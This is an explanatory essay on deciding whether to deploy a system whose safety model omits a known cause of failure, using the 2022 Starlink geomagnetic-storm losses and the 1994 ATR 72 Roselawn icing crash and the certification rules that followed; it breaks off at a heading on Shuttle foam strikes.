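# Deciding whether to deploy a system when its safety model leaves out a known cause of failure

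## What a safety model covers and what it can leave out

Before an aircraft, a reactor, a spacecraft or a piece of software goes into use, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. That decision usually rests on a safety model, the calculations and tests engineers use to estimate how likely the system is to fail under stated conditions. Every safety model leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. The decision is difficult when the people responsible know of a cause of failure that the model omits. Operators and regulators have faced this problem in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power, automated driving and language models. A satellite launch in 2022 is a convenient example for introducing the terms, because the physics is simple and only hardware was at stake.

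### The Starlink launch of 3 February 2022

On that day SpaceX launched 49 satellites for Starlink, its internet network, from Kennedy Space Center. The rocket released them into an elongated orbit whose lowest point, the perigee, was about 210 km up, and each satellite was to climb from there to roughly 550 km on its own electric thruster. A geomagnetic storm was in progress. These storms are disturbances of Earth's magnetic field that begin when a cloud of magnetised gas arrives from the Sun, and they heat the upper atmosphere. The heated air expands, which raises the density at any given height and so increases the drag on satellites there. Thirty-eight of the 49 satellites fell back and burned up.

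SpaceX's *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022), a statement published five days after the launch, explains that the company chose the low orbit so that any satellite that failed its first checks would soon fall out of orbit instead of staying up as debris. This safeguard against debris also exposed the satellites to thicker air.

The deceleration from drag is

a = ½ ρ v² C A / M

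where ρ is the density of the air, v the satellite's speed through it, C a drag coefficient that depends on shape, A the area facing the flow and M the mass. Half as much air again therefore means half as much drag again, and A is the only term an operator can change quickly. SpaceX tried to change it by ordering the satellites to fly edge-on, "like a sheet of paper".

Accounts differ on what happened next. The company first said that the satellites were in this safe mode but could not leave it to start climbing. *Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022* (Fang, Kubaryk and colleagues, 2022) later reported that the team got only 11 of the 49 into the protective attitude. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at SpaceX. In both accounts, the loss involved attitude control as well as altitude. A satellite has to hold steady to thrust in the right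 direction, and the thick air made that very hard. A satellite that could not thrust stayed low, where the air was thickest.

The Space Weather Prediction Center, the US government's civilian forecasting office, issued geomagnetic storm watches, warnings and alerts from 30 January through 5 February, according to the National Weather Service's *NOAA, satellite industry leaders identify solutions after a geomagnetic storm* (2022). On 1 February, the center forecast that a moderate storm was likely on 2 February, with minor-storm effects lingering into 3 February. Minor and moderate are the two lowest grades on its five-step scale. The storm peaked on 3 February, a day later than forecast, and was weaker than expected. A second storm followed on 4 February, which Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Space Weather During the Starlink Satellites Destruction Event*, describe as unexpected.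 None of the center's alerts covered air density or satellite drag, so SpaceX had to work out for itself how a minor storm would affect satellites at 210 km.

Fang and colleagues report that before every launch the Starlink team estimated drag with NRLMSISE-00, an empirical model fitted to past measurements of the atmosphere. For the predicted storm, the team expected about 50 percent more density. The paper compares NRLMSISE-00 with WAM-IPE, a physics simulation that the forecasting center runs on minute-by-minute readings of the solar wind. For midday on 4 February, at 210 km, NRLMSISE-00 gave a density rise of up to 20 percent over the ten-day average, while WAM-IPE gave at least 50 percent in most regions and more than 100 percent in some. According to the Starlink team's later analysis, the extra density in the simulation was roughly the amount needed to drive the satellites into safe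 hold. The forecast storm was stronger than the one that arrived, which may partly explain why the team expected a 50 percent rise before the launch when NRLMSISE-00 gave at most 20 percent for the day itself.

Other groups put the rise lower. Dang and colleagues simulated a rise of 20 to 30 percent at 210 km on 4 February, with regional peaks above 60 percent. Berger, Dominique and colleagues (2023), in *The Thermosphere Is a Drag*, found a rise of at least 20 to 30 percent compared with the nine days before launch. Kataoka and colleagues (2022), in *Unexpected space weather causing the reentry of 38 Starlink satellites*, got less than 25 percent from a newer version of the empirical model and up to 50 percent from their own physics simulation. The simulation result agrees with the extra drag SpaceX measured from its satellites' GPS data. Some of this spread comes from the papers using different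 baselines.

Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues (2025), in *NORAD tracking of the 2022 February Starlink satellites*, doubt that density explains the losses at all. They note that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that tracks objects in orbit, never listed 32 of the lost satellites, and infer that those 32 came down almost at once, faster than any published mechanism allows. They also keep open a remote possibility that satellites collided during release. But tracking can miss an object that is not where the launch plan put it, as they partly grant. They also cite SpaceX as saying that the satellites kept communicating until re-entry, and Berger and colleagues date re-entry to about 7 February, which counts against an almost immediate loss. The best account still seems to be that the storm raised atmospheric density, which increased drag and brought the satellites down. Position and speed data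 for even a few of the lost satellites would help a good deal, and Guarnieri and colleagues ask SpaceX to publish them.

### The parts of a safety model

A *driver* is a condition or process that causes or worsens failure, such as the storm. An *environment model* describes the conditions a system will meet in use, including their severity and frequency. Engineers design and test the system against it. For this launch, the environment model consisted of the week's space-weather forecast and the range of air density that SpaceX expected its satellites to meet.

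A *transfer model* applies a result from one setting to another. NRLMSISE-00, for example, calculates air density at a given height from an index of magnetic activity. Another transfer model has to use that density to determine whether a satellite can hold its attitude and climb.

The *envelope* is the range of conditions in which someone has shown the system to be safe. For Starlink launches, that range was calm space weather. According to *SpaceX - sailing close to the space weather?* (Hapgood, Liu and Lugaz, 2022), the 36th launch in three years was the first to meet a storm. *Minor storm, major impact*, a bulletin from STCE, a Belgian solar research centre, checked the magnetic conditions one day after each of the 30-odd earlier launches and found nothing comparable. The storm was ordinary for the Sun but outside the range that the launch record covered.

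### Where the gap can lie

An environment model may leave out a cause of failure altogether. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) describes twelve satellites that came down around the extreme storm of 10 May 2024. Most of them had begun to lose height faster before the storm arrived. The paper links this early decay to solar flares and strong ultraviolet radiation, which, like storms, heat the upper atmosphere. A large flare can raise density in low orbit by up to 60 percent. An operator who listed only geomagnetic storms as hazards would have left out flares and ultraviolet radiation.

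A safety model can also include the driver but lack a transfer model connecting it to damage. In February 2022, the forecasting center had a storm on its charts but no product to estimate the resulting drag. SpaceX was arguably in a worse position because it had a transfer model that understated the response. An inaccurate model is harder to notice than a missing one, since it still produces a number.

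The remaining possibility is that the tests sample conditions unlike those of use. Thirty-five launches in calm space weather are evidence only about launches in calm space weather. The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years. SpaceX built up its record in a quiet stretch, and Hapgood and colleagues expected more storms as the cycle climbed towards a peak in 2025. As the record grew, the conditions of use were becoming less like the conditions it covered. With AI systems, the mix of inputs and situations in the tests is called the *evaluation distribution*, and the mix that the system meets in use is the *deployment distribution*. A gap between them limits the evidence from the tests in the same way.

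These problems need different fixes. Better storm forecasts would not have corrected NRLMSISE-00, and a perfect model of air density would not have helped a team that left flares off its list. More launches in calm weather would not have helped with either problem.

### Known and unknown omissions

An *omitted driver*, in the strict sense, is a cause of failure that somebody responsible knows of or has heard about, but that the safety model or test set leaves out. The February storm only partly qualifies. SpaceX ran the forecast through its drag estimate, but the estimate left out the second storm and the full response of the air. A driver that nobody has thought of falls outside the definition. The people who approve a system can fairly be held responsible for a hazard they know about, but it is harder to say what responsibility they have for one that nobody has described.

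*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how often a plant could have an accident from the frequencies of the failures that lead to it. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the input numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from contributors to risk that the assessment leaves out. In the Starlink case, the exact level of magnetic activity on 4 February involves parameter uncertainty, the choice between NRLMSISE-00 and WAM-IPE involves model uncertainty, and a drag estimate without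 flares involves completeness uncertainty.

Doubtful parameters, doubtful models and omissions affect a calculation differently. An analyst can put a probability distribution on a doubtful parameter, and the range of the result widens to match. If the model is in doubt, the analyst can run alternative models and compare the results. An omission doesn't widen the range at all. If a plant's assessment leaves out earthquakes, the calculated frequency of core damage has the same error band whether the plant stands on solid rock or next to a fault. A narrow error band is therefore no sign that the assessment is complete, and money spent on narrowing it further may go entirely to the part of the problem that the assessment already covers.

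Drouin and colleagues further divide completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and omissions that they don't. In their examples of known omissions, a plant may have no earthquake model, or analysts may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also leave out fires started by earthquakes because they believe the contribution is negligible, or ageing because there is no generally agreed method for modelling it. Analysts can set a worst case only for omissions they know about, so regulators treat the two kinds differently.

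### Adding the omitted condition to the risk

A calculated risk holds only for the conditions in the model. To get the total, one has to add the rest:

total risk = modelled risk + (q × f)

where q is the chance of meeting the omitted condition and f is the chance of failure once in it. (Strictly, the modelled risk should carry a factor of 1 − q, for the occasions when the omitted condition is absent. When q is small this makes no difference worth having.)

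Suppose an aircraft's modelled risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 10 million per flight. The model omits a condition that occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 and is fatal in 1 encounter in 100. This condition adds a risk of 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million per flight, which brings the total to eleven times the figure in the safety case. Neither probability looks alarming alone, because a pilot could fly for a whole career without meeting the condition, and 99 of 100 crews who did meet it would land and might not mention it.

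Halving the modelled risk by redesigning the aircraft would reduce the total risk by less than 5 percent. The omitted term would be as small as the modelled one only if the condition were fatal in just 1 encounter in 1,000, or occurred on just 1 flight in 100,000. So even rough estimates of q and f may be more useful than greater precision in everything else. If the model omits several conditions, their terms can be added, provided the conditions rarely occur together. If they do occur together and make each other worse, the sum will be too low.

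q also depends on when it is estimated. Hapgood counted one storm in 36 launches, and 38 of 49 satellites failed in that storm. Multiplying these rates gives an average loss of about 2 percent per satellite, on the crude assumption that the storm was typical and all launches are alike. This average is the right figure for planning a programme of launches, but it is badly wrong for deciding whether to launch on a particular day. On 3 February the storm was already under way, so q was close to 1 and the expected loss was close to the full 78 percent.

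### What failure-free trials can show

An operator who cannot calculate f may hope to settle the matter by experience: the system has run many times and nothing has gone wrong. There is a standard way to turn such a record into a limit. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

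p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for large n is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten clean trials give a limit of 26 percent, where the shortcut gives 30. A hundred give 2.95 percent, and from there on the shortcut is good enough for any purpose.

If none of the 35 Starlink launches before February 2022 lost its satellites to drag, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of such a loss is still 8.2 percent, or about one launch in twelve. That limit applies only to launches in calm weather. None of the earlier launches went into a storm, and with no trials the upper limit for storm launches is 100 percent.

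For storm risk, each launch counts as one trial, however many satellites it carries, because the formula needs independent trials and satellites from the same rocket meet the same weather. SpaceX had launched well over a thousand satellites by then, and counting a thousand of them as separate clean trials would wrongly lower the limit to 0.3 percent.

The same arithmetic shows why engineers calculate risks. Supporting a figure of 1 in 10 million by trials alone would take about 30 million flights without a failure, which no manufacturer can fly before certification. The low figures that regulators ask for therefore have to come from models, and the people who approve a system rely most heavily on the model for risks too small for testing to confirm. An ordinary test programme is also likely to miss the omitted condition. If the condition occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, a programme of 1,000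 flights has a 90 percent chance of never meeting it. Test crews have to look for it deliberately, which they can do only if somebody has told them what to look for.

### The choices open to a decision-maker

Someone who knows of a gap, and has to decide before anyone can close it, can do one or more of the following:

- Wait until the missing driver is in the model, or until the dangerous condition has passed.
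- Bound the unknown, by giving it the worst value it could plausibly take and seeing whether the decision still stands.
- Restrict use with an operating limit, a rule that keeps the system out of conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe.
- Add margin: extra strength, distance or allowance to cover what the model may have wrong or missing.
- Release in stages with monitoring, starting small and widening use only as the results allow.
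- Accept the gap and go ahead.

After the satellite losses in February 2022, SpaceX mostly responded by adding safety margin. Its launch on 21 February went to an initial orbit of 300 km and, as Hapgood and colleagues note, carried 46 satellites instead of 49. Most launches kept to starting heights above 300 km until June, according to Fang and colleagues. SpaceX also upgraded its systems to cope with more drag at low insertion heights and began to use past densities from WAM-IPE in its drag modelling. The higher orbit reduced the payload by about 6 percent. It also weakened the original safeguard, because a dead satellite takes longer to fall from 300 km than from 210 km. Delaying the earlier launch would have been a smaller sacrifice at the time, because the weather was calmer again after 5 February. But SpaceX would have had to treat a minor-storm forecast as a reason to hold a launch,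 and its 35 launches in calm conditions had given it no reason to do so.

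## Aircraft certified for icing without freezing drizzle

SpaceX added margin after losing its satellites, but the regulators of aircraft icing relied on it from the start. They required manufacturers to show that an airliner could fly safely in a defined range of icing clouds, which did not include freezing drizzle or freezing rain. They assumed that an aircraft built to this standard would have enough margin for anything worse. Most large airliners turned out to have that margin, but the ATR 72, a French-built regional aircraft with two propeller engines, did not. On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 flying as American Eagle Flight 4184 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

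### The envelope in Appendix C

Aircraft pick up ice when they fly through supercooled water, drops that are still liquid below 0 °C and freeze on contact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies airliners under rules called Part 25. Appendix C to those rules is the environment model for icing. It defines continuous and intermittent exposure by the cloud's liquid water content, drop size, temperature and extent.

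Engineers describe the drop size of a cloud by its median volume diameter, the diameter at which half the water is in larger drops and half in smaller ones. The envelope stops at about 50 microns, a twentieth of a millimetre. Freezing drizzle and freezing rain, together called supercooled large drops, lie beyond it. Large drops are too heavy to follow the air around a wing as small ones tend to, so they strike further back. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, an online study of the Roselawn accident, manufacturers typically decide how far back to extend the ice protection by calculating where 40-micron drops will land.

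The FAA explains the omission by saying that researchers knew very little about large drops when they did the work behind Appendix C. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, cited later data from the 1950s in a 1996 letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation*. The data, which came from NASA's forerunner, NACA, showed that the median drop diameter in ordinary layer clouds could reach 70 microns or more.

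The envelope's designers aimed to include 99 percent of icing encounters. At that rate, an airline whose aircraft met ice 10,000 times in a winter would leave the envelope about 100 times, sometimes in large drops. The NTSB considered freezing drizzle and rain a routine possibility in winter across much of the northern United States.

Testing inside the envelope was also limited. For the ATR 72 and the shorter ATR 42, the FAA accepted a small number of test points, all well within the boundaries. None covered the near-freezing temperatures at which water runs back along the wing before it freezes. In a test two months after the accident, ice built up behind the working part of the ATR 72's ice protection at a median droplet diameter of only 57 microns. The aircraft had very little margin beyond the edge of the envelope, and nobody had tested it close enough to the edge to discover this.

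### How Flight 4184 lost control

The ATR 72 clears ice from its wings with pneumatic boots, rubber strips along the leading edge that inflate to crack the ice off. Its ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, have no hydraulic power, so the pilots have only their own strength on the control wheel to move them and to resist the air pushing on them.

Flight 4184 left Indianapolis at 14:55 for a scheduled 45-minute trip to Chicago. Air traffic control had the crew circle at 10,000 feet for 39 minutes. At 15:33 the crew extended the wing flaps to 15 degrees, which brought the cabin floor level. Extended flaps let a wing carry the same weight at a lower angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air), and drops can then freeze further back on the upper surface. The aircraft was passing in and out of drizzle and rain, with some drops as large as 2,000 microns, or two millimetres.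 Ice formed behind the boots. When the boots inflated, they broke off the ice in front but left a ridge behind them, just ahead of the ailerons.

At 15:56 the controller cleared the flight down to 8,000 feet. The crew retracted the flaps, so the wing needed a higher angle of attack. As the angle passed 5 degrees, the airflow behind the ridge separated from the wing. Air pressure normally pushes an aileron towards a stable position, but this time the force reversed and deflected the ailerons. Investigators call this an aileron hinge moment reversal. Within about half a second the ailerons had swung more than 13 degrees, the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft was rolling to the right. The bank angle reached 77 degrees.

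The angle of attack then fell, the ailerons moved back almost to neutral and the aircraft began to right itself. But the elevator, which controls pitch, was now moving to raise the nose. The angle of attack passed 5 degrees again, the ailerons swung over again and the aircraft rolled onto its back. It came out of the cloud in a steep dive. Both pilots saw the ground and pulled up, and at that speed the load broke off the outer sections of the wings.

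The crew knew there was ice. One pilot mentioned it, without alarm, about nine minutes before the upset and again about two minutes before. According to the NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002), a reply to French objections to its accident report, the aircraft had not lost significant performance during the hold, and the pilots had no reason to think the boots were failing. Holding with the flaps out also gave them more protection against a stall, in which a wing loses lift because it meets the air at too high an angle. ATR's own 1992 brochure on bad-weather flying recommended extending the flaps on entering freezing rain. Extending the flaps reduced one hazard but made another worse, as did SpaceX's choice of a low orbit to avoid leaving debris.

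### Who knew about freezing rain

The NTSB had raised the subject in 1981, when it published a study of aircraft icing and sent recommendations to the FAA. After the Roselawn accident, it replaced two of them with a request to widen the envelope. In the study, the NTSB also pointed out a contradiction in the operating rules. Severe icing is defined as icing that overwhelms an aircraft's protection or forces an immediate diversion, yet the rules allowed any aircraft certified for icing to fly into it. In its revised findings, the NTSB (2002) kept its judgement that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on the 1981 recommendations.

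The more specific warnings came from incidents with the ATR 42. Between December 1988 and January 1994, five of these aircraft rolled in severe icing without a command from their pilots, though all five crews recovered. The first incident, at Mosinee, Wisconsin, involved Simmons Airlines, which also operated Flight 4184. Air Mauritius and Ryan Air each had a similar upset in 1991, and Continental Express had one at Newark in 1993 and another at Burlington, Massachusetts, nine months before Roselawn.

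After Mosinee, the FAA proposed to require vortex generators, small fins that keep the airflow attached to the wing, on every ATR 42. It named freezing rain as a cause of uneven ice on the wing and argued that a design change was better than repeated inspections or special operating procedures. The French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, replied that the incident had most probably followed a long flight in freezing rain, which had left uneven ice in front of the ailerons. By the summer of 1989, the manufacturer and both regulators had connected freezing rain with a loss of roll control. Freezing rain nevertheless remained outside the certification envelope, and pilots had no explicit order to avoid it. In 1991, Simmons sent its pilots a memorandum setting out the conditions for flying ATRs in freezing drizzle and light freezing rain.

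ATR analysed the later incidents and sent its analyses to the DGAC, which passed only the Mosinee analysis on to the FAA. The agreement between France and the United States required the DGAC to report corrective actions that it had made mandatory, and the other incidents had led to none. After the crash, NTSB investigators found that the FAA had little of the relevant material, while the airline's parent company had a great deal.

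### The dispute over foreseeability

The FAA maintained that nobody could have foreseen Roselawn from the five earlier incidents. It argued that a stall had started the roll in each of them, whereas at Roselawn the ailerons moved first, and that the earlier crews had not met unusually heavy control forces. ATR and the DGAC agreed, adding that the ATR 42 crews had been flying with flaps retracted, whereas the Roselawn crew had held for a long time with flaps at 15 degrees. Except at Newark, they said, the earlier crews had also been close to the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, after a loss of performance that should have alerted them. The DGAC and the FAA also argued that vortex generators, the remedy for the earlier incidents, would not have prevented Roselawn, because the air had already separated where they needed to work.

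The NTSB based its reply on flight recorder data. In every incident the ailerons had moved in the direction that made recovery harder, in some cases faster than any pilot or system on the aircraft could have moved them. This happened at angles of attack between 7 and 12.5 degrees, too low to trigger the ATR's stall protection, which pushes the control column forward to lower the nose at 15.3 degrees. ATR and the DGAC attributed the Newark upset, at 7 degrees, to severe turbulence, but the recorder showed vertical forces varying by only 0.2 g either way, much less than severe turbulence would cause.

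The NTSB also relied on the aircraft's development history. Two weeks after the crash, ATR engineers told investigators that some early aileron designs for the ATR 42 had produced reversals at low angles of attack, and that ATR had set the stall protection partly to keep pilots from encountering these reversals. ATR had not explained this purpose to the regulators, because no rule required it to. The engineers also agreed in principle that ice beyond the certified conditions could cause a reversal before the protection acted. Their agreement is weak evidence of what they knew earlier, since it came after the crash. ATR's chief test pilot told the public hearing that "had we known it before, of course, we would have done something."

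The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, accepted that regulators and the industry had not sufficiently recognised the danger of freezing drizzle, but it blamed the crew and the airline. ATR had warned its customers about freezing rain, and Simmons had told its pilots to stay out of icing when they could. The pilots stayed in it, used a flap setting that their manual did not provide for in a hold, chatted with a flight attendant and never reported the ice to controllers. The NTSB answered that no manual warned against using flaps in icing and that both pilots were at their posts when the upset came, but it withdrew a sentence saying that the conversation had played no part in the accident. The BEA's argument also depends on whether the warnings could have worked. ATR's brochure told pilots to look for heavy rain and for clear, unusually shiny ice. When an Air Force tanker later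 sprayed an ATR 72 with artificial drizzle, none of these signs appeared.

In September 2002 the NTSB revised its conclusions. The original report gave three causes: ATR's failure to disclose what it knew, the DGAC's poor oversight and the DGAC's failure to inform the FAA. The revised probable cause is the loss of control itself, after a ridge of ice formed from drops larger than the certification envelope covered. The NTSB listed the conduct of ATR, the DGAC and the FAA as contributing factors. It said it no longer wished to suggest that anyone had known these exact circumstances could fully deflect the ailerons. It now held only that the available data might have prompted research that would have revealed the danger.

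The revised position is hard to fault. The FAA and the French side showed that nobody had predicted this sequence of events, but their case was much weaker for freezing rain in general. Freezing rain was an omitted driver in the strict sense, because the responsible people knew of it. They lacked a transfer model linking large drops to a ridge at a particular place on the wing, and the ridge to the ailerons. But they didn't need that model to prohibit flying in freezing rain, because five losses of control, most likely all outside the envelope, were reason enough. Making the prohibition work would have been harder, since pilots had no reliable way to recognise the conditions.

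### Orders to leave severe icing

After the crash, the FAA reviewed the ATR's certification. The tanker tests confirmed that a ridge could form behind the boots, and flights in dry air with artificial ridges attached to the wing nearly reproduced the accident. ATR designed boots that reached further back on the outer wing, and the FAA required them. The change applied to one aircraft type, and the NTSB was still unsure that it would work for every combination of drop size, temperature, speed and flap setting, because the tests had covered only some of them.

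For other types, the FAA set operating limits through legally binding airworthiness directives, which covered 27 models with pneumatic boots and unpowered roll controls. The directives gave pilots three visual cues: ice in places that do not normally collect it, ice on the wing behind the protected area, and ice further back than usual on the propeller spinner. A pilot who saw any of these had to leave the icing conditions and could not use the autopilot, which can hide early signs of control problems. Pilots could no longer fly holding patterns in icing with flaps extended. If the flaps were already extended, pilots had to leave them extended until the airframe was clear of ice.

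The FAA wrote "severe icing" in these orders instead of "freezing drizzle" because pilots already knew the term. It was also more practical, since a pilot cannot measure drops but may be able to see ice in the wrong place. But the limit takes effect only after the aircraft has crossed it. The cues are also imperfect, as some reports of aircraft with ice behind their boots did not mention ice on the side windows, which the tanker tests had identified as a sign of freezing drizzle.

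The FAA also asked manufacturers to check similar aircraft for the Roselawn mechanism. Most attached a one-inch strip in front of one aileron, taxied at high speed and used the result to calculate how hard a pilot would have to hold the wheel in flight. Every aircraft passed, with forces below the regulatory limit of 60 pounds. But the NTSB found that holding Flight 4184 level at the start of the upset would have taken 60 pounds, which was also within the standard. It was concerned that the force arrived suddenly and without warning, which a limit on the size of the force does not address.

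The Embraer EMB-120 was one of the two models flown through the tanker's spray in this review. In January 1997 an EMB-120 flying as Comair Flight 3272 rolled out of control near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB attributed the crash to ice on the wings combined with low airspeed and retracted flaps. The fleet review had checked for one way of losing control, so its favourable result was weak evidence about others.

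In recommendation A-96-56, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers test aircraft in all the conditions in which they may fly, or otherwise show that they are safe there. Where a manufacturer could not do so, the FAA should prohibit flight in those conditions and give crews the means to tell for certain when they were in them. Before Roselawn, pilots widely believed that an aircraft approved for icing could handle any icing. Under A-96-56, approval would instead cover only the conditions in which the aircraft had been shown to be safe. Giving crews a way to identify the prohibited conditions is as important as the prohibition itself, which is of little use if they cannot tell when it applies.

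In December 2007, 26 years after the NTSB pointed out the contradiction in its study, the FAA revised its guidance for pilots to say that aircraft approved for known icing should not fly into severe icing.

### Appendix O and the rule of 2014

A recommendation issued with A-96-56 was for the FAA to add freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the envelope. In 1997 the FAA gave the job to an advisory group of regulators and manufacturers. Its members disagreed on many points, and the Ice Protection Harmonization Working Group's *Task 2 Working Group Report on Supercooled Large Droplet Rulemaking* (2005) includes competing statements on whether manufacturers had to test in natural large-drop icing and whether aircraft with certain design features should be exempt. The FAA published the final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), 20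 years and four days after the accident.

The rule added Appendix O, which defines icing conditions with large drops, as Appendix C does for smaller ones. Most of its numbers came from research flights by NASA and Environment Canada. Large drops were hard to find. The flights produced 48,301 half-minute observations in icing, about 400 hours in total, but the analysts could use only 5 percent of them. Many of the rest contained ice crystals, which distort measurements of drop size.

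Some members of the public objected that the sample was too small and that it ignored wetter clouds recorded by the University of Wyoming. The FAA replied that the Wyoming aircraft had lacked the probes needed to tell drops from ice particles, and that the data as a whole were statistically similar to the data behind Appendix C. Commenters also objected that the two envelopes have no clear boundary, so a pilot would have to make a scientific judgement about which one the aircraft was in. The FAA answered that each manufacturer would have to show during certification that its crews could tell when they had gone beyond their approved conditions.

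Section 25.1420 gives manufacturers three options:

- Detect large-drop icing, and show that the aircraft can safely leave all icing after meeting it.
- Show that the aircraft can operate safely in part of Appendix O, and can detect and escape the rest.
- Show that it can operate safely throughout Appendix O.

The first is known as detect-and-exit. It turns the emergency orders of the 1990s into a certification standard and adds a burden of proof.

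The section applies only to aircraft with a maximum take-off weight below 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and to aircraft of any weight on which airflow can move the controls, as it could on the ATR. The FAA exempted the rest because certified aircraft above that weight had good service histories. Weight does not directly affect where ice forms, but it is a proxy for features such as powered controls, which heavier aircraft tended to have when the FAA surveyed the fleet.

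The FAA estimated the rule's benefits at $583 million and its costs at $61 million, in 2012 dollars. Discounted at 7 percent a year, benefits are $127 million and costs are $42 million. The ratio of benefits to costs falls from more than nine to one to three to one, presumably because design and testing costs come early and accidents are avoided later. These totals also cover new requirements for engines and for flight in ice crystals, so they do not measure the value of the large-drop requirement alone. For aircraft the FAA lists as other than large airplanes, it estimated benefits of $221 million and costs of $33 million before discounting.

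### Predicting the ice

Appendix O describes the weather, but a designer also has to know what ice that weather will leave on a particular wing and how the aircraft will fly with it. *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, by Hood and Douglas, reports that no aircraft had shown direct compliance ten years after the rule. The paper is undated but cites a web page consulted in March 2025. Hood and Douglas both work for Boeing and argue for an easier means of compliance that a manufacturers' group has proposed, so they have an interest in portraying the current one as unworkable. Their technical claims are specific enough for others to check. They also thank FAA and NASA staff for contributions, though this does not commit either agency to the conclusions.

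For Appendix C, designers use computer codes and icing wind tunnels to predict ice shapes early in a project. Nobody has validated either for the whole of Appendix O. Large drops splash, break up and run back along the surface before they freeze, and the codes handle this poorly. The codes also leave out ice that wears away or falls off. Tunnels have difficulty producing the right drops. Large drops sink as they travel, lag behind the airflow and can arrive 10 °C warmer than the surrounding air. By one estimate, a tunnel would need a narrowing section 175 metres long to correct these faults for freezing drizzle, and a longer one for freezing rain. Existing tunnels can also produce up to four times as much water as the upper limit in Appendix O.

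Flight tests could in principle fill the gap, but the natural conditions are rare, and the Air Force tanker, which could reproduce only part of the freezing drizzle range, has retired with no known replacement. Flight tests also come at the end of a project, after six to ten years and billions of dollars, when it is too late to change the wing. Only one known flight programme has tried to record the size and shape of large-drop ice in the air, using a Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft.

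Detect-and-exit still requires the manufacturer to show that the aircraft can fly with the ice it collects before the crew notices, during the two minutes after that, and on the way out. It also requires a detector that can distinguish between the two icing envelopes, which overlap below 40 microns. Hood and Douglas also raise the operational objection that leaving all icing could cause mass diversions around a busy airport, with aircraft carrying ice for longer than if they had landed. They also object that airlines would face this restriction on new aircraft but not on old ones. These objections are reasonable, though they come from a company that would bear some of the cost.

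Hood and Douglas acknowledge that the FAA took a different view when it wrote the rule. It stated firmly in 2014 that manufacturers had adequate methods, provided they used the existing tools conservatively and applied engineering judgement. In its guidance, the FAA accepted that flight testing might have to be the main method for freezing rain. It also reprinted unchanged the working group's 2009 assessment, which had found many of the tools immature. The FAA seems to have expected the tools to improve once the rule existed. They have improved somewhat for freezing drizzle, helped by more than €24 million in research funding. Most of the funded projects left out freezing rain with a median drop size above 40 microns, the part of Appendix O that Hood and Douglas think produces the most dangerous ice.

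### What a good service record covers

If the codes were right to predict very bad ice, large airliners should have had accidents or serious incidents, but none is known to have lost control in large-drop icing. Hood and Douglas offer three possible explanations. The codes may exaggerate the ice because their physics is wrong or because they don't account for ice eroding and shedding. Features common on large aircraft, such as heated leading edges and roll control by spoilers (panels that rise from the top of the wing), may protect against the ice. Or the margins from meeting Appendix C may also be enough to cover large drops.

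Which explanation is correct hardly matters for the existing fleet, but it matters a great deal for a new design. If the codes exaggerate, a new wing may be as safe as an old one. If heated edges and spoilers are responsible, the record applies only to aircraft that keep them. If the margins are responsible, a more efficient wing with smaller margins could lose the protection without anybody noticing. Hood and Douglas remark that aircraft now seldom hold for the 45 minutes the rule assumes, and hardly ever in large drops, so the clean record may also be partly due to encounters being short or rare. In that case, it would be weak evidence of how an aircraft would perform in a long one.

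European regulators allow a method called comparative analysis, in which a manufacturer shows that a new aircraft resembles an existing fleet that has made at least two million flights without an accident or serious incident in large-drop icing. With no such events in two million flights, the 95 percent upper limit on their rate is about 1.5 per million flights in all weathers. The limit per encounter with large drops is much higher. If 1 flight in 1,000 met large drops, the fleet would have had 2,000 encounters, and the limit would be about 1 event in 670 encounters. Small manufacturers may never reach two million flights, however good their record.

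The method also depends on new aircraft resembling old ones. Hood and Douglas name several designs that do not, including blended wing-bodies, in which the fuselage merges into the wing, and NASA's truss-braced wing, a long thin wing held up by struts. The American weight exemption would cover a heavy aircraft of this kind if its controls were powered, although its weight would no longer indicate the features that made older heavy aircraft safe. The FAA foresaw this in 2014 and reserved the right to impose special conditions on large aircraft with unusual designs. It would still need a way to judge whether a design met them.

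Hood and Douglas suggest that regulators and manufacturers agree on standard ice shapes for designers to use until the codes improve. This would be a form of bounding analysis, and the bound would be hard to choose. A shape that is too mild would not cover freezing rain. The shapes the codes now predict are so severe that an aircraft designed for them would have to fly much faster than today's fleet, and Hood and Douglas expect the extra speed itself to reduce safety.

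## NASA's decisions on Shuttle foam and the Orion heat shield

NASA, the US space agency, has to judge its crewed spacecraft on far fewer flights than the makers of large airliners, whose fleets have flown millions of times. The Space Shuttle had flown 112 times before Columbia's last mission, and the Orion capsule had flown around the Moon only once when NASA decided to put a crew in it. In both programmes, earlier flights had revealed a fault that threatened the heat protection, and NASA flew astronauts before removing the fault. Columbia broke up on its way home, while Orion returned safely.

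### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

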